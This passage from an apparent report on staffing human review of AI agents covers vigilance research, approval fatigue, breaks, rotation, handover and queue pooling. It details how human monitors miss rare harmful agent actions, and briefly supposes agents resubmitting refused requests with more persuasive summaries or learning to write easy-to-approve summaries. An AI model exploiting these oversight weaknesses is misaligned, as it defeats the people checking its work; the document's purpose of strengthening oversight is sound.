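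It is uncertain how much attention declines over time, and results from experiments with complicated displays vary. Jerison asked people to monitor three displays and found that detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours. But their observers missed many signals throughout, so a steady detection rate can still be too low.

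Some of the best workplace evidence comes from breast screening. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined four years of records from one English centre, covering seven readers and more than 170,000 cases. The rate at which readers recalled women for further tests was 2.3 percent higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This shows that professional judgments shift during a session, but the drop in recalls may reflect fewer unnecessary tests rather than more missed cancers.

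### Watching a stream and judging separate requests

The double jump in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such brief signals with a screening image, which stays in view until the reader moves on. Similarly, at the subscription company, a reviewer monitoring live activity can miss a brief sign of trouble, whereas an approval request waits on the screen. A reviewer who daydreams in front of a request only delays it, unless they approve it without reading it.

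Vigilance research therefore fits monitoring better than approval. Research on visual search, in which people inspect a series of images and decide whether each contains a target, is a closer match for approval. The match is still imperfect because an account reviewer mostly reasons about rules and records, and may see all the relevant facts but draw the wrong conclusion.

### Why people miss what is rare

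Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often targets appeared in a search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. This low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement because it depends on how often targets occur, not on how long a person has been working.

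Studies of simulated baggage screening help explain why people miss rare failures. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also need stronger evidence before reporting a target, so both false alarms and detections fall. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that habit may be part of the problem, because a person who has pressed "no" hundreds of times may press it again before finishing the search.

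Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer raised detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, as would happen if people became more willing to report a target.

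Paying reviewers for overall accuracy can in effect reward them for missing rare harm, because a strict criterion then minimizes their mistakes. Suppose that one account change in 1,000 is harmful and that the reviewer from the earlier example has a d′ of 2. To make the fewest mistakes, this reviewer should raise an alarm only at a suspicion score above about 4.5, and would then catch less than 1 percent of harmful changes. Someone who approved everything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. If the company instead counts one missed harm as heavily as 1,000 false alarms, the best criterion returns to about 1, and the reviewer catches 84 percent of harmful changes.

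### Most alarms are false

Rarity can also make most alarms false, even when the reviewer is fairly accurate. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, which is less than 2 percent.

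Catching more of the harmful actions barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. A reviewer who caught all of them but still flagged 5 percent of harmless actions would be right in just under 2 percent of alarms. Cutting false alarms to 1 percent of harmless actions, with the catch rate still at 90 percent, would raise that share to about 8 percent.

The subscription company checks about 400 actions an hour, or 9,600 a day. At these rates, its reviewers would raise about 490 alarms a day, of which nine would be real. If a specialist spent 10 minutes on each alarm, the company would need more than 80 hours of specialist time a day. The specialists would also learn that nearly all alarms are false, and might begin to dismiss them.

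The alarms are still useful. A flagged action is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and an unflagged action has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being harmful. Whether it is worth doing 56 investigations for each real harm depends on how serious the harm is and how much effort each check takes. If a quick look at the payment records settles most alarms, the workload may be quite reasonable.

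### Reliable machines and complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less carefully than its error rate warrants. Reliable machines encourage complacency because checking them rarely turns up an error. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each case handles about 160 in an eight-hour shift. If 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful, the reviewer will see a harmful one about once every six shifts. If better agents reduce that rate to 1 in 10,000, the reviewer will see one about once every three months of full-time work. The company has fewer failures, but its reviewers get less practice at recognizing them and have less reason to expect them.

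*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a military simulation as evidence that attention also declines in more realistic work. In it, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours. Among other tasks, they checked software that marked tanks as enemy targets, and then approved or rejected its advice on whether to fire. The software's advice was right about 87 percent of the time for one group and 60 percent for the other.

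Students with the less reliable software judged the tanks about equally well throughout the first 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see that the end was near. Their performance declined more slowly than in most laboratory tests. The late recovery suggests that motivation played a part, since students whose mental resources had run out should not have improved.

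The group with more reliable software accepted its advice much more often. This is sensible up to a point, and the group also made more correct decisions overall. But students didn't rely on the software more as they tired. On the tank task they accepted less of its advice as time passed, relying on it too much at first and too little by the end. So complacency isn't simply tiredness, and a rested reviewer can be complacent too. The simulation can't show how people treat a machine that is right 99.9 percent of the time, because even the better software was wrong in roughly one case in eight.

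### Approval requests from AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues point to approval fatigue as well as the loss of skill, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer." In approval fatigue, users who have seen many harmless requests gradually start approving new ones without reading them. Users have to understand the agent's plan and foresee the consequences of each step, but the screen mostly prompts them to click "approve."

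Published approval rates are high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of all requests. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a routine command.

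Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence, because the company knew which request was dangerous. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

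The decline fits approval fatigue, but about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. If breaks restored everyone to that level, most reviewers would still approve it. The company reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can tell whether they failed to recognize the command, demanded too much evidence or didn't read it.

Professional reviewers might do better. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, and checking permissions was not their main job. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, a company that relies on human approval should measure its own rate before assuming that it is much higher than 13.6 percent.

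People can miss bad requests even when they aren't tired and the requests aren't rare. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually let through about 40 percent of these seven. The session was short and more than a third of the actions were bad, so the most likely explanation is that people didn't recognize the problem or didn't mind it.

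Yan also tested whether fewer requests would help. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule let the agent act freely, made it ask first, or forbade the action. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group let through about 60 percent of the bad actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the bad actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them. The result shows that reducing the number of requests isn't enough, but it doesn't prove that fewer requests do harm, because the two designs differed in several ways.

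Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make the effect clear, for example because it included a script's name but not what the script would do. Because all the reports involve damage, they can't show how often automatic approval causes it.

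*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model to show how extra review can backfire. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes the next approval more automatic. Beyond some point, another request reduces overall protection because it weakens review of the others more than it helps. A system that refers 500 actions a day to one reviewer can therefore be less safe than one that refers five. The model involved no human subjects, and the best number of requests depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

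### Surveys of mental fatigue

Surveys suggest that many people find overseeing AI tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers conducted for Boston Consulting Group. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI had experienced the mental fatigue the survey described, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro gives the rate as 26 percent in marketing, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent among managers.

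Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload (Rogelberg 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). High oversight meant, for example, reading and interpreting text that a language model had written, while low oversight included leaving an agent to complete administrative tasks. The finding therefore concerns the burden of checking, and an agent that needs little checking may not be tiring to supervise.

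These figures are self-reported and come from a single point in time. People in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired, without the AI causing the tiredness. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes when they felt this fatigue, but the survey didn't measure how many AI errors they missed. The company could use the survey as a reason to ask its reviewers about their workload, but not to estimate the share of AI errors they catch.

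Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that such effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The tasks do differ, but it is not yet known whether reviewers improve with experience. A company could find out by following the same people for several months.

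They also describe how tired reviewers could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and may count an approval as a success. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the subscription company trained its agents on its reviewers' decisions, every wrongful refund a tired reviewer approved would count as a success, and the agents could learn to write summaries that are easy to approve.

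## Shifts, breaks, rotation and handover

A company can try to protect its reviewers' attention by limiting how long they stay on watch, giving them breaks, and rotating them to other tasks between watches. But whenever one reviewer leaves the screen, another has to learn what the agents are doing, so the schedule also has to cover handover.

Time away from the screen requires more staff. If reviewers watch for W minutes and then spend B minutes away, the company needs (W + B)/W people for every position it keeps filled. Supervising 200 agents at ten per reviewer takes 20 positions. Filling them would require 30 people per shift if reviewers watch for 40 minutes and then spend 20 minutes away, or 25 if they watch for two hours and then spend 30 minutes away. A company that sets a limit without hiring enough people will probably break it. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air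 traffic controllers' associations, gives this warning about Japan, which introduced stricter limits on controllers' time in position without recalculating how many controllers it needed.

### What breaks and changes of task restore

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 521 students watch for small ovals that appeared slightly farther from the centre of a screen than usual. After three and a half minutes, the students either continued, rested for just under two minutes, or spent that time on another task. Sensitivity (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.86 to 0.91 among those who rested, fell from 0.87 to 0.83 among those who continued, and changed little among those who switched tasks. Of the other tasks, remembering letters helped most, and it had the least in common with watching for ovals.

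In a similar experiment with 266 students, responses slowed less after a switch to watching for letters, but sensitivity fell as much as it did without a switch. A reviewer who moves from checking refunds to checking address changes may likewise get little relief.

The resting students saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell argue that if people don't know when a break will end, waiting for it to end can become a vigilance task. By that reasoning, a reviewer who has to answer alerts during a break is still doing a vigilance task.

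Other experiments found less difference between resting and changing tasks. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, found that resting and changing tasks both reduced the slowing of responses, even though people rated the other task as more demanding than the monitoring task. But people who had no break detected targets just as accurately. Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, found that accuracy fell significantly only among students who worked straight through. The study had only 45 students, and the advantage of rest over no break could have been due to chance. Students' minds wandered more over time in all three groups.

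Laboratory sessions like these are far shorter than a shift. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) is the best summary of research on breaks during longer work. This meta-analysis combined 22 samples, totaling 2,335 students and employees, who took breaks lasting from seconds to ten minutes. The breaks reduced fatigue by 0.35 standard deviations, so the average person who took one felt less tired than about 64 percent of the comparison group. Energy rose by a similar amount.

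On average, short breaks improved performance by only 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. For cognitive tasks, probably the closest to reviewing, the estimate was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. These figures may understate the benefit, because in 12 of the 22 samples the comparison group also had some kind of break. Longer breaks helped performance more, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very demanding work. The company has good reason to give short breaks for its reviewers' sake, but it shouldn't count on the breaks to help reviewers catch more wrongful refunds.

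### Limits at airports

The strictest limit on watching comes from airport security. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. In between, screeners may take a break or do another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand.

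The 20-minute limit on continuous screening is meant to protect detection, but it probably comes from laboratory vigilance research rather than from tests of baggage screening. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) attributes that account to an airport security expert. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested the limit with professional screeners in a simulated hour of work. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others worked straight through. Detection did not get worse in either group, though screeners without breaks reported more distress.

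Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) then tested longer spells on real baggage in a four-month trial at an international airport, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The airport's software added fictional threats to some images so the researchers could measure how many each screener caught. Both groups caught about 86 percent. Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were handling many images a minute.

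An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues cite, found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they missed 6 percent of the fictional threats at first, 8 percent after 20 minutes and 13 percent after 30.

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider having screeners work for 30 to 40 minutes at a time. However, screeners in their trial could stop when they felt tired, and sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the trial can't show what would happen if everyone had to work for an hour. Screeners also differed greatly, and these differences explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on watch, workload, date and time of day combined. Choosing and training the right reviewers may therefore matter more than adjusting how long they work without a break.

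The trial's numbers don't apply directly to supervising AI agents. A screener spent about four seconds on an image, while an account reviewer spends three minutes on a case and has to reason about it. The trial's more useful lesson is that the limit should depend on workload. When a failure at the bank fills the approval queue, reviewers may need shorter spells than on a quiet afternoon.

### Limits in air traffic control and content moderation

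Air traffic controllers work much longer spells. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, dates the country's first scheme for controllers' hours to 1992. A forum post by PPRuNe Radar (2008), in the thread *ATC VOLUNTARY OVERTIME BAN*, quotes the scheme's rule that controllers get a break of at least 30 minutes for every two hours of duty, with spells of up to four hours where work was light and intermittent. In another thread, *A Question of SCRATCOH*, a controller described a local agreement at the Swanwick control centre for 90 minutes on and 30 off. According to a summary by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, EU rules now require each air traffic provider to specify a maximum spell in its rostering system.

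These limits are meant to manage fatigue and partly reflect local agreements. Nobody appears to have derived them from how often controllers miss conflicts between aircraft. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) reports that ergonomics has no agreed standard, grounded in vigilance research, for how long anyone should monitor continuously. It cites a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in several occupations, which is hard to reconcile with two-hour spells. The decline may be smaller, though, for a controller who is constantly talking to pilots than for a passive observer.

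Content moderators have limits on their work because it can expose them to killings, abuse and self-harm, and the psychological harm may build up even if they stay attentive. In 2017, after two former moderators sued it, Microsoft said that it limited how long employees could review images of child abuse each day. Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019) reported that moderators working for a Facebook contractor in Phoenix had two 15-minute breaks, a half-hour lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" a day. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over moderators' mental health. It also promised counselling, and tools that mute videos and show them in black and white.

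These exposure limits are meant to protect moderators' welfare, and companies do not seem to have published detection rates that would justify a particular number of minutes. They also work differently from limits on continuous watching, because a ten-minute break may refresh a moderator but does not reduce the number of disturbing videos in the day's queue. To reduce exposure, a company has to cap the daily total or give the moderator other material.

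Account reviewers will see far less of this, but some customers send threats or write about suicide. The subscription company should track who receives these messages. If it sends them all to its most experienced reviewer, that person's job may be much harder than it looks on the schedule.

### Alternating supervision with the work itself

Rotation can also guard against skill loss if reviewers spend part of their time doing the agents' work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. She added that the first people to monitor an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. One of her remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator where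 this was impossible.

At the subscription company, the first reviewers might be former customer service staff who have handled thousands of refunds, but their replacements, hired to watch agents, may have no experience handling refunds themselves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence that using AI can weaken a professional's unaided performance. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

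The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the AI was off. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on occasional practice. After the AI arrived, the centres used it only on some days, so the doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without it. If the decline was real, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

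Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless recommend rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task and holding regular exercises without AI. This is sensible, but they don't specify how much practice is enough. The company could reserve some customer requests for its reviewers to handle from start to finish, and check the quality of that work every few months. The reserved requests should include ordinary ones, because reviewers who see only the cases the agents can't handle may forget what a normal refund looks like.

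### What a better handover can achieve

Most account changes take minutes, but an agent moving 5,000 customers to a new price plan might run for two days and span six shifts. Hospitals face a similar problem because patients stay longer than a doctor's shift.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a standard handover called I-PASS among trainee doctors in nine children's hospitals. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions. The hospitals also trained the doctors, restructured their written handover documents, had senior staff observe handovers and give feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the new method in use.

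The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries from preventable errors fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old methods, so other improvements could account for some of the drop. But injuries that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which suggests that the patients had not just become healthier. The hospitals changed many things at once, so the effect of the checklist without the training and observation is unknown.

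Evidence from air traffic control is less encouraging. The Federal Aviation Administration's *En route operational errors* (2008) reports that US controllers have long made more errors soon after taking over a position, and that efforts to improve the briefing between controllers had not reversed this pattern. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of research on controllers' time in position found that errors were most numerous in the first 30 minutes. Raw counts exaggerate the pattern, because every spell includes a first half hour but only long spells include a fourth. Still, if the start of a spell is risky, very short spells create more risky starts. An eight-hour shift has three changes of reviewer with two-hour spells, 11 with 40-minute spells and 23 with 20-minute spells.

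A briefing may fail to prevent early errors because it conveys facts without giving the newcomer a feel for what is happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel before taking over. An incoming reviewer could likewise watch the agents with the outgoing reviewer before becoming responsible for them.

EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004) recommends that the outgoing air traffic controller stay nearby for a few minutes after the briefing to answer questions, and that colleagues wait until the handover is complete before adding information. SKYbrary's *The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)* lists common problems, including too little overlap, one controller hurrying to leave, and friendly conversation that interrupts the briefing.

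### What to hand over about a running agent

A handover on an agent needs some information that a hospital handover does not, chiefly because the agent's own account may be false. It should contain:

- **Urgency:** whether the agent is running normally, needs close watching or needs action now.
- **Goal and limits:** what the agent is trying to do, who requested it, what it may not do, and any instructions that people have changed since it started.
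- **Work done:** the actions it has taken, which of them nobody can undo, and which ones the reviewer has checked against company records rather than accepting from the agent's summary.
- **Current step:** what it is doing now and when it can safely pause. If it has cancelled a customer's old plan, for example, it should start the new one first.
- **Open and refused requests:** what it is waiting for, and what earlier reviewers refused and why.
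- **Connections:** other agents or people that depend on its work.
- **Next risks:** what might go wrong in the coming hours, what to do about it, and whom to call.
- **Confirmation:** the incoming reviewer repeats the main points, opens the log and accepts responsibility by name.

Refused requests are easy to overlook. Suppose a reviewer refuses a $900 refund at 2:30 and goes home at 3:00. If the agent resubmits the request at 3:10 with a more persuasive summary, the next reviewer may approve it without knowing about the refusal.

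An agent can draft most of the handover notes from its log, which saves time. But the outgoing reviewer should mark what they have verified, or the agent's mistakes will reach the next shift looking as if a human had checked them.

At the hospitals' pace of 2.5 minutes per patient, handing over ten agents would take 25 minutes. A reviewer with 15 minutes could cover six in full. It makes more sense to discuss the agents with long runs, open problems or recent refusals, and leave the rest to the written notes.

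### The cost to familiarity

A reasonable objection to rotation is that reviewers learn how particular agents behave and lose this knowledge when they move. Someone who has watched the price-plan agent for a day may know that it always pauses at customers with two addresses, and may notice when it doesn't. A newcomer may learn this only after the agent has made a mistake.

For routine work, the loss may be small. If all 200 account agents run on the same model with the same instructions, most of what a reviewer learns from one applies to the others, and each customer's case is new. Familiarity matters more for agents with long runs or unusual permissions. But a reviewer who has seen an agent do well for weeks may stop checking it carefully.

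The company can keep most of the benefit by having the same two people alternate on the same agents. Each person then returns to agents they left 40 minutes earlier, and someone new takes over only when the shift changes.

### A sample rota

With 200 agents and ten per position, the subscription company could assign a pair of reviewers to each of its 20 positions. On a shift from 7:00 to 15:00, one partner watches the agents while the other handles customer requests by hand, and they swap every 40 minutes. After most spells, the partner coming off watch takes a ten-minute break and then works by hand for about 30 minutes. Once per shift, each partner takes the whole 40 minutes as a meal break. The partner due to go on watch reads the notes a few minutes before the swap, because a reviewer with ten agents has no time for a long briefing.

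The next pair arrives at 14:45. By then the partner who is off watch has written the shift notes. The new pair reads them and watches alongside the other partner until 15:00. That partner stays a few more minutes to answer questions.

| Part of the rota | Evidence | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes on watch | Airport trial supports 30 to 40 minutes | Whether this suits slower, more complicated cases |
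| 20 to 30 minutes when the queue is very busy | Detection fell over time at high workload in two airport studies | The exact length, and what counts as busy |
| Ten-minute breaks without alerts | Short breaks reduce fatigue | Whether reviewers will catch more failures |
| About two and a half hours of work by hand | One observational study suggests that unaided skill can decline | Whether this is enough, or more than necessary |
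| Daily cap on disturbing messages | Moderation companies' experience of harm to staff | The number of messages |
| Same pair on the same agents | None that tests pairs directly | That familiarity outweighs the risk of trusting the agents too much |
| Structured notes with confirmation | Errors fell after nine hospitals introduced I-PASS | Whether the benefit carries over to agents |
| 15-minute overlap between shifts | Custom in control rooms | The exact length |

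The 15 minutes match UK CAA guidance for air traffic controllers, which excludes up to 15 minutes of handover time from the incoming controller's duty period. The company should pay reviewers for the overlap, or they will have a reason to cut it short.

SKYbrary's *ATM Shift Management* describes a study in which risk was highest on night shifts and rose with each successive shift up to the seventh. The company could therefore schedule fewer consecutive nights and allow longer breaks at night, though the study doesn't show how much this would reduce missed failures.

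The rota puts 40 people on each shift, two for each of the 20 positions. Between watches, they do a total of about 100 hours of customer work by hand per shift. If the company has much less of this work, three people could share two positions, with 40 minutes on watch and 20 off. This takes 30 people plus cover for meals, but it leaves little time for practice, and each person has to know 20 agents instead of ten.

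## Shared pools, fixed assignments and escalation tiers

The sample rota uses fixed assignment, in which each reviewer is responsible for a named subset of the fleet. Each pair of reviewers has ten agents of their own. The reviewers get to know their agents, and if one goes wrong, it is clear who should have noticed. But a request has to wait when its reviewer is busy, even if a colleague is free.

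In a shared pool, whichever reviewer is free takes the next case from any agent in the fleet. Cases wait less, and a rush from ten agents doesn't land on one person. But the reviewer may know nothing about the agent behind a case. Someone who sees one odd refund may not know that a colleague saw another from the same agent an hour ago.

Escalation tiers divide the work by difficulty. Generalists take every case first and pass the hard ones to specialists, so a fraud expert doesn't spend time approving address changes. But the hard cases wait in two queues, and two people have to read them. Specialists also never see a hard case that a generalist mistook for an easy one.

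### Why pooling shortens waits

Suppose two account reviewers each have their own queue. Requests reach each of them at random, 9.6 an hour on average, and a review takes five minutes on average, so each reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time. A request then waits an average of 20 minutes before its review begins. If the two reviewers share one queue, the average wait falls to just under 9 minutes, because neither reviewer is ever idle while a request is waiting for the other.

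*SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, uses the standard formula for the average wait:

W = P/(cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of requests each can review per minute, λ is the number of requests that arrive per minute, and P is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. For one reviewer, P is 0.8, and W is 0.8/(0.2 − 0.16) = 20 minutes. For two reviewers, P is 0.71, and W is 0.71/(0.4 − 0.32) = 8.9 minutes.

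Larger pools shorten the wait further. In the table, every reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, not counting the extra reading that pooling may require.

| Reviewers sharing a queue | Average wait | Extra time per case that would bring the wait back to 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | – |
| 2 | 8.9 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 5 | 2.8 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 20 | 19 seconds | 70 seconds |

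These figures assume that requests arrive independently at a steady rate, any reviewer can take any case, cases are taken in order of arrival, and no request leaves the queue early. They also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the wait would be 10 minutes with one reviewer and about 4.5 minutes with two, so pooling would still cut the wait by more than half.

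Review times may vary more as AI takes on more of the work. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, giving more tasks to AI changes both the average time a person spends on a task and how much that time varies. A company that filters out easy cases could therefore have fewer reviews but find it harder to predict how long each will take.

The assumption about arrivals is also imperfect. An agent that is waiting for approval usually makes no new requests, which is why the earlier calculation for one reviewer with ten agents gave a wait of only about 6 minutes. But agents that share a model can all get stuck on the same problem at once, and pooling then helps little because no reviewer is free.

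Waiting matters most when a request has a deadline. In an example from *SARC*, an agent must get a manager's approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody decides within ten minutes. If reviewers were as busy as those above and every request stayed in the queue until reviewed, about 54 percent of requests would wait longer than ten minutes in separate queues, and 32 percent in a queue shared by two reviewers. The system would then refuse many orders only because no reviewer reached them in time. With 20 reviewers sharing a queue, such long waits would almost disappear.

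### When the gain disappears

A reviewer who doesn't know an agent may need extra time to work out what it has been doing. In a pool of two, 32 extra seconds per case are enough to cancel the whole reduction in waiting time from pooling, because the reviewers are already busy 80 percent of the time and the extra reading raises that to 88 percent. If they started out busy only half the time, it would take about 94 extra seconds per case to cancel the reduction. At the original load, 75 extra seconds per case would keep every reviewer busy all the time, and the backlog would keep growing no matter how many people shared the queue.

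As with handovers, the extra time should be short for routine refunds, but a newcomer to the price-plan agent may need several minutes.

Pooling can also change how fast people work. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, analysed records of 231,081 patients at a Californian emergency department. In August 2008, part of the department stopped drawing patients from a common queue and began assigning each one to a doctor on arrival. Patients' stays then became 10 percent shorter, a reduction of 32 minutes for an average patient of medium severity, although queueing theory predicts longer waits after such a change. The later journal version compares the change with a control group and reports 17 percent shorter stays and 9 percent shorter waits.

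Song and colleagues suggest that the doctors worked faster because they could see their own waiting patients and controlled their own beds. With a common queue, a doctor near the end of a shift could avoid taking another patient by slowing down. This would be social loafing, which means working less hard in a group than alone.

The study covers one hospital, and its doctors could save time in ways reviewers can't, such as chasing test results and freeing beds. A reviewer can save time mostly by reading less. Song and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were faster because they gave worse care, and ruled out that explanation. If approvals speed up after the subscription company gives reviewers their own queues, the company should also check whether reviewers are missing more failures.

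### Two operators and 24 robots

Queueing calculations measure delay, not how well people work. Several experiments have compared people's performance under shared pools and fixed assignments by asking pairs of people to run 24 simulated robots in a search for disaster victims. Some pairs split the robots, with 12 for each person, and others shared all 24.

*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) found a marginal advantage for fixed assignment. Pairs who divided the robots between them searched a larger area than pairs who shared them, but found no more victims. Operators directed each robot by setting points for it to drive to, and earlier experiments had shown that controlling 12 robots this way pushed a person to their limit or past it. This workload may have left operators little attention for coordinating with a partner.

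In later work, pairs performed better when their robots planned their own paths, but *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) calls the effects of team organization "equivocal." A companion paper, *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010), reports that the results favoured pairs who shared authority over the pool, though some of these pairs divided the robots between themselves. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) makes the same comparison and adds that automatic path planning might weaken operators' grasp of the situation.

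Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli (2012) give the fullest account of the effects of pooling in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*. They tested 48 people in 24 pairs, each for three 25-minute sessions. Those with fixed assignments could see their partner's robots on the map but not through the robots' cameras. Those who shared a pool of robots could see through every camera and take over any robot their partner wasn't using.

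The two arrangements showed no significant difference in the number of victims found or missed. But people in pools reported a lower workload, especially less effort and frustration, and this difference was clearest for the more heavily loaded member of each pair. Partners in pools also differed more in how many victims each found, which suggests that the better searcher took on more of the work. Gao and colleagues add that people with fixed assignments may have felt more pressure because nobody would catch what they missed.

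Sharing robots took some coordination. Pairs who shared a pool talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 seconds for pairs with fixed assignments. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors in marking victims, though talking may not have been the cause. Pairs with fixed assignments spent more time steering robots by hand.

The experiment was small and had a fixed number of victims to find, so it could have missed a modest difference in performance. It is also weak evidence about larger pools, which shorten waits much more than a pool of two. A newcomer can catch up on a robot more easily than on an AI agent. The experiments therefore probably understate both the benefits and the drawbacks of pooling for AI agents. Their best-supported result is that sharing can make the work feel easier without reducing performance.

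### Who chooses the next case

In a shared pool, reviewers can choose cases from a list, or software can assign them one case at a time. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe two experiments that compared these methods. In each, 30 people working alone searched for victims while rescuing robots that had failed.

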